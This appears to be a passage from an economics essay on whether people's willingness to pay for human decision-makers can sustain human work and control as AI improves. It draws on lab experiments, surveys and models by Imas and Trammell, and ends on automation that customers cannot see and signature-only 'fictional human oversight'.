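The switching date also depends on how θ changes with the decision or the person's circumstances. Suppose three people each have a premium of $100 for a decision in which the human's work is worth $600 to them. The first would always give up $100, the second 16.7 percent of whatever the human's work is worth, and the third 0.2 percent of her income, which is $50,000. The table shows when they switch. In the first three rows, the human and the machine always cost the same and start out equally good. In the last two, the machine is free and its quality never changes.

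| Situation | Fixed sum | Share of the stakes | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine improves 5% a year | 3.1 years | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Machine improves 5% a year, and the human's work is worth $60,000 | 12 days | 3.1 years | 12 days |
| Machine improves 5% a year, and so does income | 3.1 years | 3.1 years | 3.6 years |
| Human charges $80 | Never | Never | Never |
| Human charges $80, rising 5% a year along with income | 4.5 years | 4.5 years | Never |

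When only the machine's price falls and wages are steady, all three people stay with the human, since each would pay more than the human charges. This result depends on the size of the premium at the time and hardly at all on its form. The form becomes crucial when wages rise, because only a premium that grows with income keeps pace with them. (Whether people's incomes would rise along with the human's price is a separate question.)

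Rising income helps much less when the machine keeps improving. Even if the third person's income grows as fast as the machine's quality, she keeps the human only about six months longer than she would if her income stayed the same. If her income grew by 6 percent a year instead of 5, she would switch to the machine after 3.8 years and return to the human after about 179, when her premium overtook D again. Someone would never switch if her premium were much larger, already equal to the value of the human's work, and grew at least as fast as the machine improved.

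For large decisions, how long the premium lasts depends mostly on whether it grows with the stakes. The Zurich premium was roughly proportional to the stakes, though only for prizes of up to about $36. For the $60,000 decision, 16.7 percent is about $10,000, or a fifth of the third person's income. Very few people on that income could give up so much just to have a human decide, so the premium probably stops growing in proportion somewhere between $36 and $60,000. Beyond that point it would last less than 3.1 years, and the larger the decision, the less time it would last.

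## Differences between people and the survival of a minority market

A representative person keeps the human option until D exceeds her premium, but a population switches gradually, starting with the people whose premiums are smallest. Once D is large, the only customers left are those who care far more than average, so the average premium is no longer much help in estimating how many there are.

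Suppose everybody in one town would pay $20 extra for a loan officer. In a second town, 95 people in 100 would pay nothing extra and the other five would pay $200, so the average is $10. When D is $15, officers keep every applicant in the first town and 5 percent in the second. When D is $100, they lose everyone in the first town but still keep 5 percent in the second.

### How much people differ

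In the Zurich delegation experiment, the premium averaged 16.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points, and 17 percent of the principals had a negative premium. In a much larger experiment, an even higher share of people preferred not to choose.

In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) first looked for two lotteries that a participant liked equally. One gave a 25 percent chance of 600 points and a 75 percent chance of 1,600. The other gave equal chances of 600 points and a larger prize, which the experimenters adjusted over ten choices to estimate when she would like both lotteries equally. They then let her choose between the two lotteries herself or leave the choice to a stranger who earned the same fee either way. Ten more questions varied the price of choosing for herself, from a charge of 600 points to a bonus of 600.

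Since she liked the lotteries equally, she had nothing to gain from picking the right one, and anything she paid must have been for the choosing itself. The matching seems to have worked. Of the 743 people who ended up making the choice themselves, 49.3 percent took the first lottery and 50.7 percent the second. (The researchers dropped 370 people whose point of indifference they couldn't find.)

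Of the remaining 1,422 people, 53.8 percent would pay to choose, 19.1 percent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 percent would pay to have the stranger choose. Those who wanted to choose would give up 184 points on average, or 14 percent of what the lottery was worth. Those who wanted the stranger to choose would give up 119 points, or 9 percent. The overall average of 67 points, about 5 percent, describes hardly anyone because the two groups' opposite preferences partly cancel out.

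When Freundt and colleagues replaced the stranger with a coin toss for another 195 people, the average fell to 33 points, although 46.7 percent would still pay to choose. Some of the premium may therefore come from a dislike of another person deciding, which wouldn't protect anyone's job from a machine. But a coin toss is a much simpler decision-maker than an AI system.

### Counting the people in the tail

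To estimate how many people would stay with a human at a high D, we need to assume how premiums are distributed. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, very large premiums are extremely rare. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the premium follows a bell curve, so most premiums are modest but a few are many times larger.

The table shows H under each assumption, with D as a percentage of the human's price. At 100 percent, the machine is free and does the job equally well. The first two columns use the mean and standard deviation from Zurich. The third uses a lognormal curve fitted to the people in Freundt and colleagues' experiment who would pay to choose, with everyone else counted as preferring the machine.

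| D | Normal, Zurich | Lognormal, Zurich | Lognormal, Freundt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 60% | 27% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| 100% | Almost zero | 0.4% | 0.1% |

For the Zurich figures, the choice of curve makes little difference at 10 percent, but at 100 percent it determines whether there is a market at all. The normal curve leaves about one person in 20 million in the market, while the lognormal curve leaves one in 250.

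When D is high, the spread of premiums also matters more than the average. At a D of 50 percent, raising the average in the first column by five points would increase H from 1.6 to 3.5 percent, while raising the standard deviation by five points instead would increase it to 5.3 percent. At a D of 10 percent, the larger standard deviation would reduce H from 67 to 63 percent.

All of these figures assume that people would pay the same percentage premium in a market as they gave up in the laboratory. The Zurich principals gave up 16.7 percent of the value of a lottery, but nobody has shown that they would pay 16.7 percent more for a human lawyer.

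A sample of 69 principals is also too small to show the shape of the tail. If 0.4 percent of the population had a premium above 100 percent, there would be a 76 percent chance that none of them was in the sample. Even if nobody in the sample had such a premium, the true share could plausibly be as high as about 4 percent. Some of the measured spread is surely noise. If random error made up half the variance, the true standard deviation would be about 11 points, and the normal curve would leave only 0.13 percent of people at a D of 50 percent.

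The larger experiment gives a rough test of the two curves. Its averages and standard deviations imply a standard deviation of about 188 points for the whole sample. With that spread, the normal curve predicts that about three of the 1,422 people would be above the highest possible price of 600 points, and the lognormal curve predicts about 21. Thirty people accepted every price they saw, which suggests that the tail is long.

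Some of those 30 may have clicked the same button without thinking. But only five people did the opposite and turned down every bonus for choosing, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all 30. The bigger problem, as in the earlier experiments, is that the stakes were small. The 600 points were 44 percent of the lottery's value but worth less than 60 pence.

### Stated payments for automation

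*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 tasks in nine areas: the household, work, travel, physical health, mental health, learning, creative work, communication and personal finance. Each person rated how much of one random task from each area an AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

The average was highest for travel (2.40) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). People disagreed widely within each area. In personal finance, 17.0 percent wanted AI to do the entire task and 18.7 percent wanted it to do none, although the average of 2.07 suggests people wanted to share the work.

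Respondents also stated what they would pay for an automated version of each task. These amounts measure demand for automation, not control premiums. Someone who would pay nothing for an AI financial adviser might pay a lot to avoid one, or might just not need advice. The median was $10 as a single payment or $5 a month, and about 30 percent of the answers were zero in both cases. But 5 percent of the single payments were $200 or more, 1 percent were above roughly $736, and one person offered $200,000. That one answer raises the average of the 2,429 responses by about $82. A survey of what people would pay to keep a human would probably also get a few very large answers, and researchers would have trouble telling which were sincere and which were typing errors.

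Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of wanting automation. People wanted 0.47 points more automation for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. They also wanted more if they were happy for the AI to take the lead, had already used AI for the task, or expected to save money. They wanted 0.08 points less for each point of worry that automation would make life less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

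Trust is largely a belief about performance, so many people who are now reluctant to automate could change their minds if machines improved. Worry about fulfilment seems more likely to last, but it was much more weakly linked to how much automation people wanted. The survey can't establish causes because people rated their trust and their wish for automation in the same sitting.

Wheeler and colleagues also conclude from written answers that people often want AI to do the work while they keep the final say. But people explicitly asked for approval, review or some other control in only 8.8 percent of the usable answers, and the researchers put the question only to those who wanted AI to do at least part of the task. Nearly 62 percent of the sample had a positive attitude to AI, so it may include few people who strongly prefer humans.

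### Who cares the most

People with large premiums have so far been hard to recognise, which makes it difficult for a business to find them or a researcher to predict where they live. In an earlier version of their paper, Freundt and colleagues found that men would pay about 34 points (2.5 percent of the lottery's value) more than women to choose for themselves. Age, income and education didn't predict the premium. Together with gender, marriage, children and speaking English, they accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation between people. Standard personality questionnaires, including several about control and autonomy, didn't predict it either, although people who described themselves as willing to take risks had somewhat higher premiums.

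Attitudes to AI follow a different pattern. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites research by Wang in which men, younger people and more educated people were more positive about AI. So men seem keener both to decide for themselves and to use AI, which makes sense if the first preference reflects self-reliance and the second reflects their view of machines.

Older people may be more likely to choose human providers. In a choice experiment on primary care, *Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision-Making* found that 64.4 percent of respondents belonged to a group that particularly valued seeing a general practitioner for an acute health problem. Members of this group tended to be older, richer, less educated and in poorer health. For a routine examination, the corresponding group was 35.0 percent. The alternatives were other staff and digital services rather than AI, so the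 result may partly reflect a preference for doctors over nurses.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that people are most averse to AI when the human alternative is an expert or someone close to them. Experts themselves may also resist AI, as the professional forecasters studied by Logg, Minson and Moore did.

The evidence on culture is thin. People in Asian countries are more likely to consider AI good for society, but Wang found that national culture mattered less than gender, age and education. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) found gaps within Switzerland by language region, as well as by gender and education. It surveyed a representative sample of 1,488 Swiss adults in the summer of 2023, and 26 percent of responses favoured leaving decisions to humans alone. That is far above the tail in the table, but the respondents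 didn't have to pay for human decision-makers.

### How many customers a human service needs

A few people who would pay a lot for a loan officer can't use one if no lender employs any. Let *N* be the number of applicants a lender can reach, *p* the fee for an officer's decision, *c* the cost of each extra decision and *K* the fixed yearly cost of offering the service at all. The lender breaks even if

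*N* × H × (*p* − *c*) ≥ *K*

The difficulty is that H depends on *p*. Suppose software is free and as accurate as an officer, so D is just the officer's fee. Keeping one officer costs $60,000 a year, and each extra decision costs nothing. In a town with 10,000 applicants a year, 300 would pay up to $150 for the officer and another 100 would pay up to $500. The lender can break even by charging $150 to each of these 400 applicants.

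Then ten of the 300 move away. To cover the officer's salary, the fee has to rise to about $154, and the other 290 switch to software. The last 100 would now have to pay $600 each, so they switch too. The town loses its officer even though 390 of the 400 customers want him as much as before. A model that took D as given would have predicted that H would fall from 4 percent to 3.9 percent.

The lender could avoid this by charging the keenest 100 customers more. At $500 each from them and $150 from the rest, it would take in $93,500. But it would have to know who they were, and age, income and education may be poor guides. It could instead offer an expensive version of the service, such as a long meeting with a senior officer, and let customers choose between the two. Serving a larger area would also help. With a million applicants and the same share of customers, a lender could keep 100 officers,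 and losing ten people would hardly affect it.

The service also needs providers whom customers consider worth the money. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for exceptional human designers in their market for computer games, since hundreds of different people might produce a few hits that a single AI model couldn't match. They found none, and the AI's games fetched more than people's at nearly every point in the distribution, including the top. Training may also get harder, because loan officers learn by judging ordinary applications, and a service with 4 percent of the market would give beginners few to judge.

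Finally, the people who care must have money, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Richer respondents were more likely to value the general practitioner for an acute problem. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, however, richer respondents leaned towards more automation, though this could be due to chance.

Organic food shows that a minority of buyers can support an industry for decades. It made up roughly 6 percent of food sales in the United States in the early 2020s, although conventional food is usually cheaper and looks much the same. Organic farms have advantages that a small-town loan officer lacks, since people buy food every week and farms can supply distant customers. Many buyers also believe that organic food is healthier, so its market share doesn't show how many people would pay for the method of production alone.

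### Private purchases and shared decisions

Someone who buys organic apples changes what she eats, but she doesn't decide what the farm next door sprays. Similarly, an applicant who pays for a loan officer gets a human decision about her own loan, but no more say over the bank's lending policy, let alone over interest rates or the courts.

A loan market can remain 4 percent human, but a shared decision can't be divided that way. Either a judge or software decides which defendants to release before trial, and the result affects everybody. So the few people who value human decisions enough to sustain a private market may not be enough to preserve human control here. Suppose two towns vote on whether each resident should pay $5 a year to keep a human judge in charge of these decisions, and residents value the judge as much as they would value a human officer for their own loan.

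| | Everyone's premium is $10 | 4% have a premium of $200, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| Average premium | $10 | $8 |
| Applicants who would pay $150 for a loan officer | None | 4% |
| Residents who would vote for the human judge | 100% | 4% |

The first town keeps its judge but loses its loan officers, while the second keeps a few loan officers but loses its judge. The second town's residents value the judge at $8 each on average, more than the $5 each would have to pay. The enthusiasts there could cover the whole cost for $125 each, but most legal systems rightly forbid private citizens to pay for the judge of their choice. Under majority rule, a mild preference shared by most people does far more to preserve human control than a strong one held by few. In the Swiss result, 26 percent is more than enough to support a private market but would lose a referendum on keeping AI out of decisions.

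A niche could still help indirectly. Officers who judge 4 percent of a country's loans keep their skills and could train others if the software failed. Regulators could also compare the officers' decisions with the software's, although applicants who choose an officer may differ from those who don't. The officers and their customers might lobby for human oversight elsewhere, as organic farmers can lobby on pesticides. But in each case, somebody with authority over the shared decision has to act.

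The size of the minority may therefore matter less than who belongs to it. A few thousand people with very large premiums could preserve a great deal of human control if they were ministers, judges and owners of large companies, but almost none if they were ordinary buyers of handmade goods. The experiments offer little evidence about how much powerful people would give up to keep decisions in human hands, particularly when their rivals are handing decisions to machines.

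## Whether rising incomes make human work more valuable

In the town with 10,000 loan applicants, only 4 percent would pay $150 for an officer. If all the applicants were ten times richer, many more might pay it. AI could make people richer by making most things very cheap, leaving them more money for whatever only a person can provide. Human time would stay scarce, because there is only one of each of us. Even a fairly weak taste for human work might last, as long as people tired of machine-made goods before they tired of human work.

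### What richer people buy

Imas made this case in April 2026, in the essay that begins with Starbucks. Google DeepMind hired him as Director of AGI Economics the next month (Blockchain.News, *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director*, 2026). His employer has an interest in the answer, but the argument relies on public data and ordinary economics.

Imas's main precedent is farming. About 40 percent of American workers were farmers in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are today, although Americans eat more than they did. Machines made food cheap, and people can only eat so much, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services. Economists call this structural change. Part of it is a price effect, since a haircut takes up more of a family's budget when food gets cheaper and haircuts don't. The rest is an income effect, since richer people want a different mix of things.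 He cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than 75 percent of structural change to income effects.

Human work gains from rising incomes only if people spend a larger *share* of their budget on it as they get richer. Suppose a family spends $20,000 a year, 10 percent of it on human services. If its budget rises to $80,000 and the share rises to 25 percent, its spending on human services grows tenfold, from $2,000 to $20,000. American households seem to behave a bit like this. In 2022, the fifth with the highest incomes spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the fifth with the lowest, and the ratio was larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

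Imas expects AI to displace workers across much of today's economy, as tractors did in farming. They would move into what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a person's involvement. He thinks demand there is unusually hard to satisfy because people want things that others can't have, as in his exclusivity experiments, and there is always someone else to compete with. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but argues that it won't fall to zero. He also limits the argument mainly to rich countries, since poorer ones that depend on commodity exports could lose their customers to automation.

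The household data are weaker evidence for this than they look. A rich family that hired a tutor in 2022 had no machine that could teach as well, so its spending shows that it wanted education, but not that it wanted a human teacher. The same problem affects Imas's observation that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. Most of those workers have their jobs at least partly because machines haven't been able to do the work.

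### Jobs that machines could have taken

Jobs that survived after a machine could do them would be better evidence. Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, collects examples in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. The player piano, which plays music from a paper roll, dates from 1895, and recorded music is nearly free. But hotels and bars still hire pianists, and more than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850. Restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, but the United States still has 1.9 million waiters.

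A reader replied that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times. The country therefore has about half as many musicians per person as it did then, although people are far richer. Waiters aren't a clear example either, because a tablet can't carry plates. Ozimek's better argument is that expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets, and that the number of staff serving each customer can rise with the price of the meal.

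Ozimek conjectures that the human touch is a "normal good", meaning that people buy more of it when their incomes rise. That wouldn't be enough for Imas's argument, because spending on a normal good can grow more slowly than income. If incomes double and spending on live music rises by half, live music is a normal good, but its share of spending has fallen by a quarter. Ozimek told Garcia (2026), in *AI and the Human Touch*, that the human touch varies so much between jobs that it's hard to quantify.

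Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call jobs "nostalgic" when people hire humans merely for being human, even though machines could do the work better and more cheaply. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. These jobs can last only if customers can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine's record is as good or better, and have enough income to pay. A robot priest could pass as human by making a few deliberate mistakes. Korinek and Juelfs think nostalgic jobs could be an important source of living wages, but that wages could still fall below what people need to survive if too few of these jobs remain.

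Rising incomes help meet the last of these conditions, provided that ordinary people share in the gains, but do little for the other two. Susskind treats taste and morality as separate limits to automation. Richer people can more easily afford to act on a taste for a human process, but they could still come to prefer a machine if it were good enough. Susskind thinks a moral conviction can persist however much machines improve, but only if it has nothing to do with results. Someone who wants human judges because they explain their decisions has no reason to keep them once a machine explains its decisions better.

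### How a mild taste could take most of the money

Philip Trammell's essay for Forethought, from March 2026, contains a simple model in which human work ends up with nearly all spending, although people care about it much less than about machine-made goods. Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, but he thinks most economic models dismiss it too easily. A person's satisfaction, or utility, is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

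where K is the amount of machine-made goods she has and L is the amount of human work she buys. Each term rises quickly at first and then levels off. Machine-made goods can give her up to 10 units of utility and human work can give her at most 1, so she could live very well without any human work at all.

What she will pay for one more unit of something depends on how much utility that unit adds. This is its marginal utility, and the formula gives

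- 10e⁻ᴷ for machine-made goods
- e⁻ᴸ for human work.

If human work added more utility per dollar than machine-made goods, everybody would buy more of it and its price would rise. Prices therefore settle in proportion to marginal utilities. Spending on each good is its price times its quantity, so the share of spending that goes to human work is

Le⁻ᴸ / (10Ke⁻ᴷ + Le⁻ᴸ)

Now let machines multiply while human work stays at one unit per person. The table shows what happens as K doubles three times.

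| Machine-made goods, K | Marginal utility of machine-made goods | Marginal utility of human work | Human work's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.37 | 93% |

When K rises from 4 to 8, people have twice as many machine-made goods, but each one is worth about 1/55 as much to them. Spending on these goods relative to human work therefore falls to about 1/27 of its previous level. Once K is above 1, each doubling cuts the goods' marginal utility by more than half, so human work's share of spending keeps rising towards 100 percent.

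The person's tastes are the same in every row. Even in the last row, human work provides only about 6 percent of her utility, but she spends 93 percent of her money on it because she already has almost all the machine-made goods she could want. At K = 2, a unit of human work costs as much as about a quarter of a unit of machine-made goods, and at K = 8 it costs as much as about 110 units. The price of human work, measured in machine-made goods, can therefore rise 400-fold without anyone caring more about humans.

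Human work is also a luxury in this model. Trammell considers an economy where K averages 5 and nearly everyone has an average income. At the resulting prices, a person with an average income spends about half of it on human work. Someone whose income is less than 38 percent of the average spends nothing on human work, while the share for an extremely rich person approaches five sixths.

But the model treats human work as a separate good that machines can't replace. That may be reasonable for a concert if the audience wants to see a human perform. It's much less reasonable for a loan decision, because a loan officer and software provide the same thing. An applicant whose income buys far more machine-made goods than before may pay more for a human pianist and still let software judge her loan application.

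### What else people could spend it on

Machine-made goods lose their value in the model because it assumes that only human work is scarce and that people never want anything new. Trammell argues that neither assumption is likely to hold. Natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and patented products could also stay scarce. If people value beaches exactly as much as human work, and the supply of both is fixed, human work's share of spending rises towards 50 percent instead of 100. With nine such goods besides human work, it rises towards only 10 percent.

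In contests such as lawsuits, demand for machine services may also keep up with supply. If a client's chance of winning depends on her share of all the legal work done on the case, doubling everyone's use of machine lawyers cuts the price by at most half, so total spending on them doesn't fall, however plentiful they become.

Imas accepts that land, energy and computing power may absorb a lot of income. He can reply that a share well below 100 percent is still substantial, and the beach example supports him as long as there are few rivals for that income. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 percent of the American economy, slightly less than mining at 1.2 percent, and the wages paid in them make up less than 0.6 percent. Trammell also concedes that there could be so many lawyers that adding more would make no difference, because the evidence would decide the case.

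### An evening with a human

Human services can also take up time that the customer would rather spend on something else, which is why even a free concert may not attract her. Trammell changes the utility function to show this:

u(K, L) = (1 − L) × N(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + L

Here L is the fraction of her time she spends on human services, and N is the quality of what machines offer. Moving a little time to human services adds 1 unit of utility per unit of time but loses N(1 − e⁻ᴷ). If the loss is greater than 1, she should spend no time on human services, even if they are free.

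Suppose K is 3, so 1 − e⁻ᴷ is about 0.95. If N is 1, an hour of machine entertainment is worth 0.95 to her and an hour with humans is worth 1, so she spends all her time with humans. If N rises to 1.1, the machine hour is worth about 1.05 and she spends no time with humans. This sudden switch seems unrealistic, and it happens only because every hour with humans is worth the same to her. We can make the first hour with humans worth more than the tenth by replacing the final L with 2√L. If machine entertainment is worth *M* per unit of time, and *M* is at least 1, she then spends a fraction 1/*M*² of her time with humans. That is 25 percent when *M* is 2 and 1 percent when *M* is 10. She never gives up human company completely, but when *M* is large, human performers get very little of her time.

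Imas's best reply is that a human service needn't take long. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, he said that performers are the wrong comparison and gave the example of a doctor. Machines could do all of the doctor's other tasks, while patients paid extra for a human to deliver the diagnosis and provide support. Patients have to hear the diagnosis anyway, so choosing a human takes hardly any extra time.

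Trammell doubts that people would care about very small human contributions, such as a pinch of salt in a machine-cooked meal. But he points out that a customer can consume a lot of human work in a short time, as when a musician plays a song that took years to write. The time objection therefore seems strongest for leisure and weakest for services like medicine, where customers aren't choosing how to spend their free time, though even there they may not pay much for the human part.

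### New goods and the American labour share

The most serious objection is that machines will keep inventing things people want. Trammell's Mongolian economists went wrong because they imagined people having more horses and yurts but didn't imagine them having cars. In the model, inventions raise the ceiling on the utility that machine-made goods can provide. Trammell writes the utility from these goods as N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N is now the ceiling.

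With N = 10 and K = 40, human work gets 33 percent of spending, as in the third row of the table (the units of K are ten times smaller here). If K doubles and N doesn't change, human work's share rises to 93 percent. If both double, the share falls from 33 to 20 percent, because the extra machine-made goods are different enough from the old ones that people don't get tired of them.

*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) finds that rising incomes and cheaper equipment have had opposite effects on the labour share in the United States. Richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce, so economic growth by itself should raise the labour share. But equipment became cheaper, and firms used it in place of workers. The labour share fell most for goods that rely heavily on equipment. Hubmer's model reproduces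 the broad path of the American labour share since the 1950s, which was fairly stable until about 1980 and then declined as the effect of technology outweighed that of rising incomes.

Hubmer estimates that equipment replaces labour readily enough for cheaper equipment to reduce the labour share, but Trammell suspects that more equipment would have raised the labour share if nobody had found new uses for it. Either interpretation is awkward for Imas, who cites the same research as evidence that richer people favour human work.

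In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell explains why the spending of rich people today may not predict how the average person will spend as incomes rise. The rich spend more than the poor on human performers, and seem to have done so since the Dark Ages. Yet people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, and they spend almost none of their income on performers. Somebody in medieval England with 40 times the average income probably spent a lot of it on servants and entertainers, while an American on $40,000 a year mostly buys things that didn't exist then.

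Imas can reply that performers are only a small part of human work, and that many artisans lost their jobs while most people were still too poor to pay extra for handmade things. He also stresses on the podcast that workers have kept about 60 percent of national income since the Industrial Revolution, despite new machines. Some of the apparent recent decline in that share may come from changes in accounting. But the share's stability is weak evidence of a taste for human work because, as Trammell points out, no product has yet had a fully automated supply chain. Even for computers and electronics, about half of the value comes from labour once suppliers' work is included.

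Imas accepts that labour's share of income would go to zero if machines produced new kinds of goods fast enough and humans didn't. He says economists lack the data to predict whether this will happen, because they haven't measured how demand for the human part of each service responds to its price. Trammell expects machines to outpace humans in producing new kinds of goods, since humans can only offer what a human body and mind can do. That seems more likely than not, but it's a guess because nobody has invented these goods yet.

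### Rich people who would rather invest

Competition for status could support human work if rich people competed by hiring more staff or buying more handmade clothes. But they can also compete by owning assets. Trammell mentions sports teams, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Jeff Bezos's rocket company. In the purest case, they compete over who has the most wealth.

People who compete this way save more, so their share of wealth tends to grow. Suppose two people start equally rich. One buys a lot of human services and her wealth grows by 3 percent a year, while the other mostly reinvests and his grows by 8 percent. After 50 years, he has 91 percent of their combined wealth. His preferences then matter far more to the economy than hers, and he may want more machines.

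Imas replies that rich people have usually wanted other people's admiration, and have built libraries to get it. When they die, their heirs or foundations often spend the money. If most people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, the return on building more machines could fall, which would make spending more attractive. These are good reasons to think that a few obsessive investors won't dominate soon. They are less reassuring in the long run because, as Trammell notes, very long lives would remove one of the main ways fortunes have broken up. Imas admits on the podcast that he has no answer to the possibility that wealth becomes so concentrated that a few such investors are enough to dominate.

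### Being well paid and being in charge

Suppose Imas is right, or even that the last row of the table comes true and human work takes 93 percent of all spending. People might still have very little control over the economy. In Trammell's model, the stock of machines grows according to

Kₜ₊₁ − Kₜ = sAKₜ − δKₜ

where *s* is the fraction of machines that build other machines, *A* is how many each of them builds in a period, and *δ* is the fraction that wears out. Human labour, L, doesn't appear in this equation at all. People earn nearly all the income by singing to one another and caring for one another, while machines build the machines. (Whether buyers would care about human work that far down the supply chain is a separate question.)

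High pay doesn't give these people the leverage that workers used to have, either. If nurses and musicians go on strike, customers will miss them badly, but the power stations and weapons factories will keep running. A government also wouldn't need much of their money. In the last row of the table, it could buy a tenth of all machine-made goods, which could include police robots, for about 1.4 percent of national income, even after its purchases raised the price. Machine-made goods are cheap there because the labour share is so high.

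Imas acknowledges that a tailor or teacher in the relational sector may still be selling her work to the owners of capital, who decide what to do with the business.

Some human jobs do carry control, and the nostalgic jobs that Korinek and Juelfs mention include judges and lawmakers. But so few people hold these jobs that losing them to machines would hardly change the labour share. In a country with 10 million carers and performers and 10,000 judges, ministers and generals, all on the same pay, replacing all 10,000 with machines would reduce the national wage bill by only 0.1 percent.

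Rising incomes also protect these jobs less directly. Someone who gets a raise may go to more concerts, but she doesn't hire more lawmakers. A richer country can more easily afford slow human courts, and its voters may choose to keep them. On the podcast, however, Trammell called the reluctance to trust machines with legislation and judging "transitional". He expects political systems run by AI to outcompete the others once they are much more efficient. That could happen through military or economic rivalry between countries, even if voters in every country preferred human government.

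*If AI is aligned, human labor may still be needed* offers a more hopeful view, which rests on distinguishing doing work from specifying what work to do. Machines might cook every meal and make every film while people still decide which ones to make. In American data, jobs heavy in management tasks grew by 20 million over the last two decades, while other jobs grew by 5 million. Deciding and directing also seemed to earn a larger wage premium in occupations more exposed to AI.

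This kind of work involves much more control than singing does. But the essay assumes that the economy will continue to serve human preferences and that machines won't have competing aims of their own, and those assumptions are much of what is in doubt. AI also couldn't do much managing for most of those two decades, so the growth in management jobs can't show that firms will keep people in them once AI can do the work.

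People can also keep control without high pay. If citizens own the machines, elect the government and can still make both do what they want, they could direct an economy in which wages are 5 percent of income. But a cellist in the economy where human work earns 93 percent of income could be very well paid and have no say in whether a data centre replaces her concert hall.

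## Automation that buyers cannot see

Someone who pays extra to hear a cellist can see that a person is playing, but not whether a person or software booked the hall, priced the tickets or decided which orchestra to fund. A premium for human work rewards only the work that buyers can see, or at least believe, is done by a person, so it gives a firm no reason to keep people in other roles.

### From the dining room back to the seed laboratory

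Suppose a restaurant charges $100 for dinner, and some diners will come only if people cook and serve it in front of them. The table uses made-up amounts to show where the $100 goes, starting in the dining room and working back.

| Stage | Typical decisions | Part of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking and serving in view of the diners | How to look after this table | $20 |
| Bookings, shifts and accounts | Who works when, and which guests get a table | $15 |
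| Buying and delivering ingredients | Which suppliers to use and what to pay them | $15 |
| Farming and food processing | What to plant and where to sell it | $20 |
| Rent, loans and insurance | Whether the restaurant can open at all | $20 |
| Equipment and research | Which ovens and seeds to develop | $10 |

Diners see only the first stage, which is 20 percent of the value. If 30 percent of diners insist on people there, and machines do everything else, their preference protects

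0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

or 6 percent of the value of all the dinners. Even if every diner insisted, the figure would be only 20 percent.

This calculation assumes that all diners spend the same amount and that nobody pays extra for human workers upstream. If the insistent 30 percent spent twice as much as everyone else, they would account for 46 percent of spending and protect about 9 percent of the value. Demand for human workers upstream could make a bigger difference. Suppose 10 percent of diners wanted people at every stage and could somehow make sure of it, while another 20 percent still cared only about the dining room. Their preferences would protect 14 percent of the value. Seventy percent of diners would have to insist on human cooks and waiters to protect as much through the dining room alone.

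People might also stay upstream because machines can't do the work yet or because the law requires a human. But preference may protect less than 6 percent, because software can take over part of the visible stage too. Imas expects this in many service jobs and gives the example of a doctor who mainly talks to patients. A waiter still provides human contact when software chooses the recommendations and times the courses, but he makes fewer decisions.

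The share of value is also a poor measure of control. A lender can close the restaurant, while a waiter's decisions rarely matter beyond one evening.

### Businesses that buy from businesses

Most buyers upstream are businesses. Suppose a wholesaler that employs people to choose its produce charges a restaurant $2 more per dinner than a wholesaler run by software. The restaurant's owner can recover the $2 only if her diners know and care that people chose the produce. Otherwise she is paying for her own preference, like the lender who keeps loan officers for her own satisfaction, and a rival can undercut her. The wholesaler has the same problem when it chooses a mill, as does the mill when it chooses a farm.

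A business may still prefer a supplier with human staff because people are better at sorting out a missed delivery, but that preference lasts only as long as machines are worse at it.

Professionals sometimes limit automation when their customers can see it. Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, had participants play experts who diagnosed clients' problems. Skilled experts were right 75 percent of the time and less skilled ones 50 percent, but clients couldn't tell them apart. After ten rounds, experts could rent an algorithm that raised their accuracy to as much as 90 percent, and clients saw who rented it. The skilled experts were much less likely to rent it, apparently because they didn't want to look unskilled. This difference disappeared when only one round remained and a reputation was no longer useful.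 The experiment didn't test hidden use, but a skilled expert who could hide the algorithm would lose this reason for avoiding it.

### A signature at the end

A firm can also have a person deal with customers while software makes the decisions. Suppose a law firm's software drafts 60 legal opinions a day, and one partner signs them all. In an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each. Every client gets an opinion signed by a human lawyer, though she may not have exercised any judgement. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight", where a reviewer is formally in charge but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to object.

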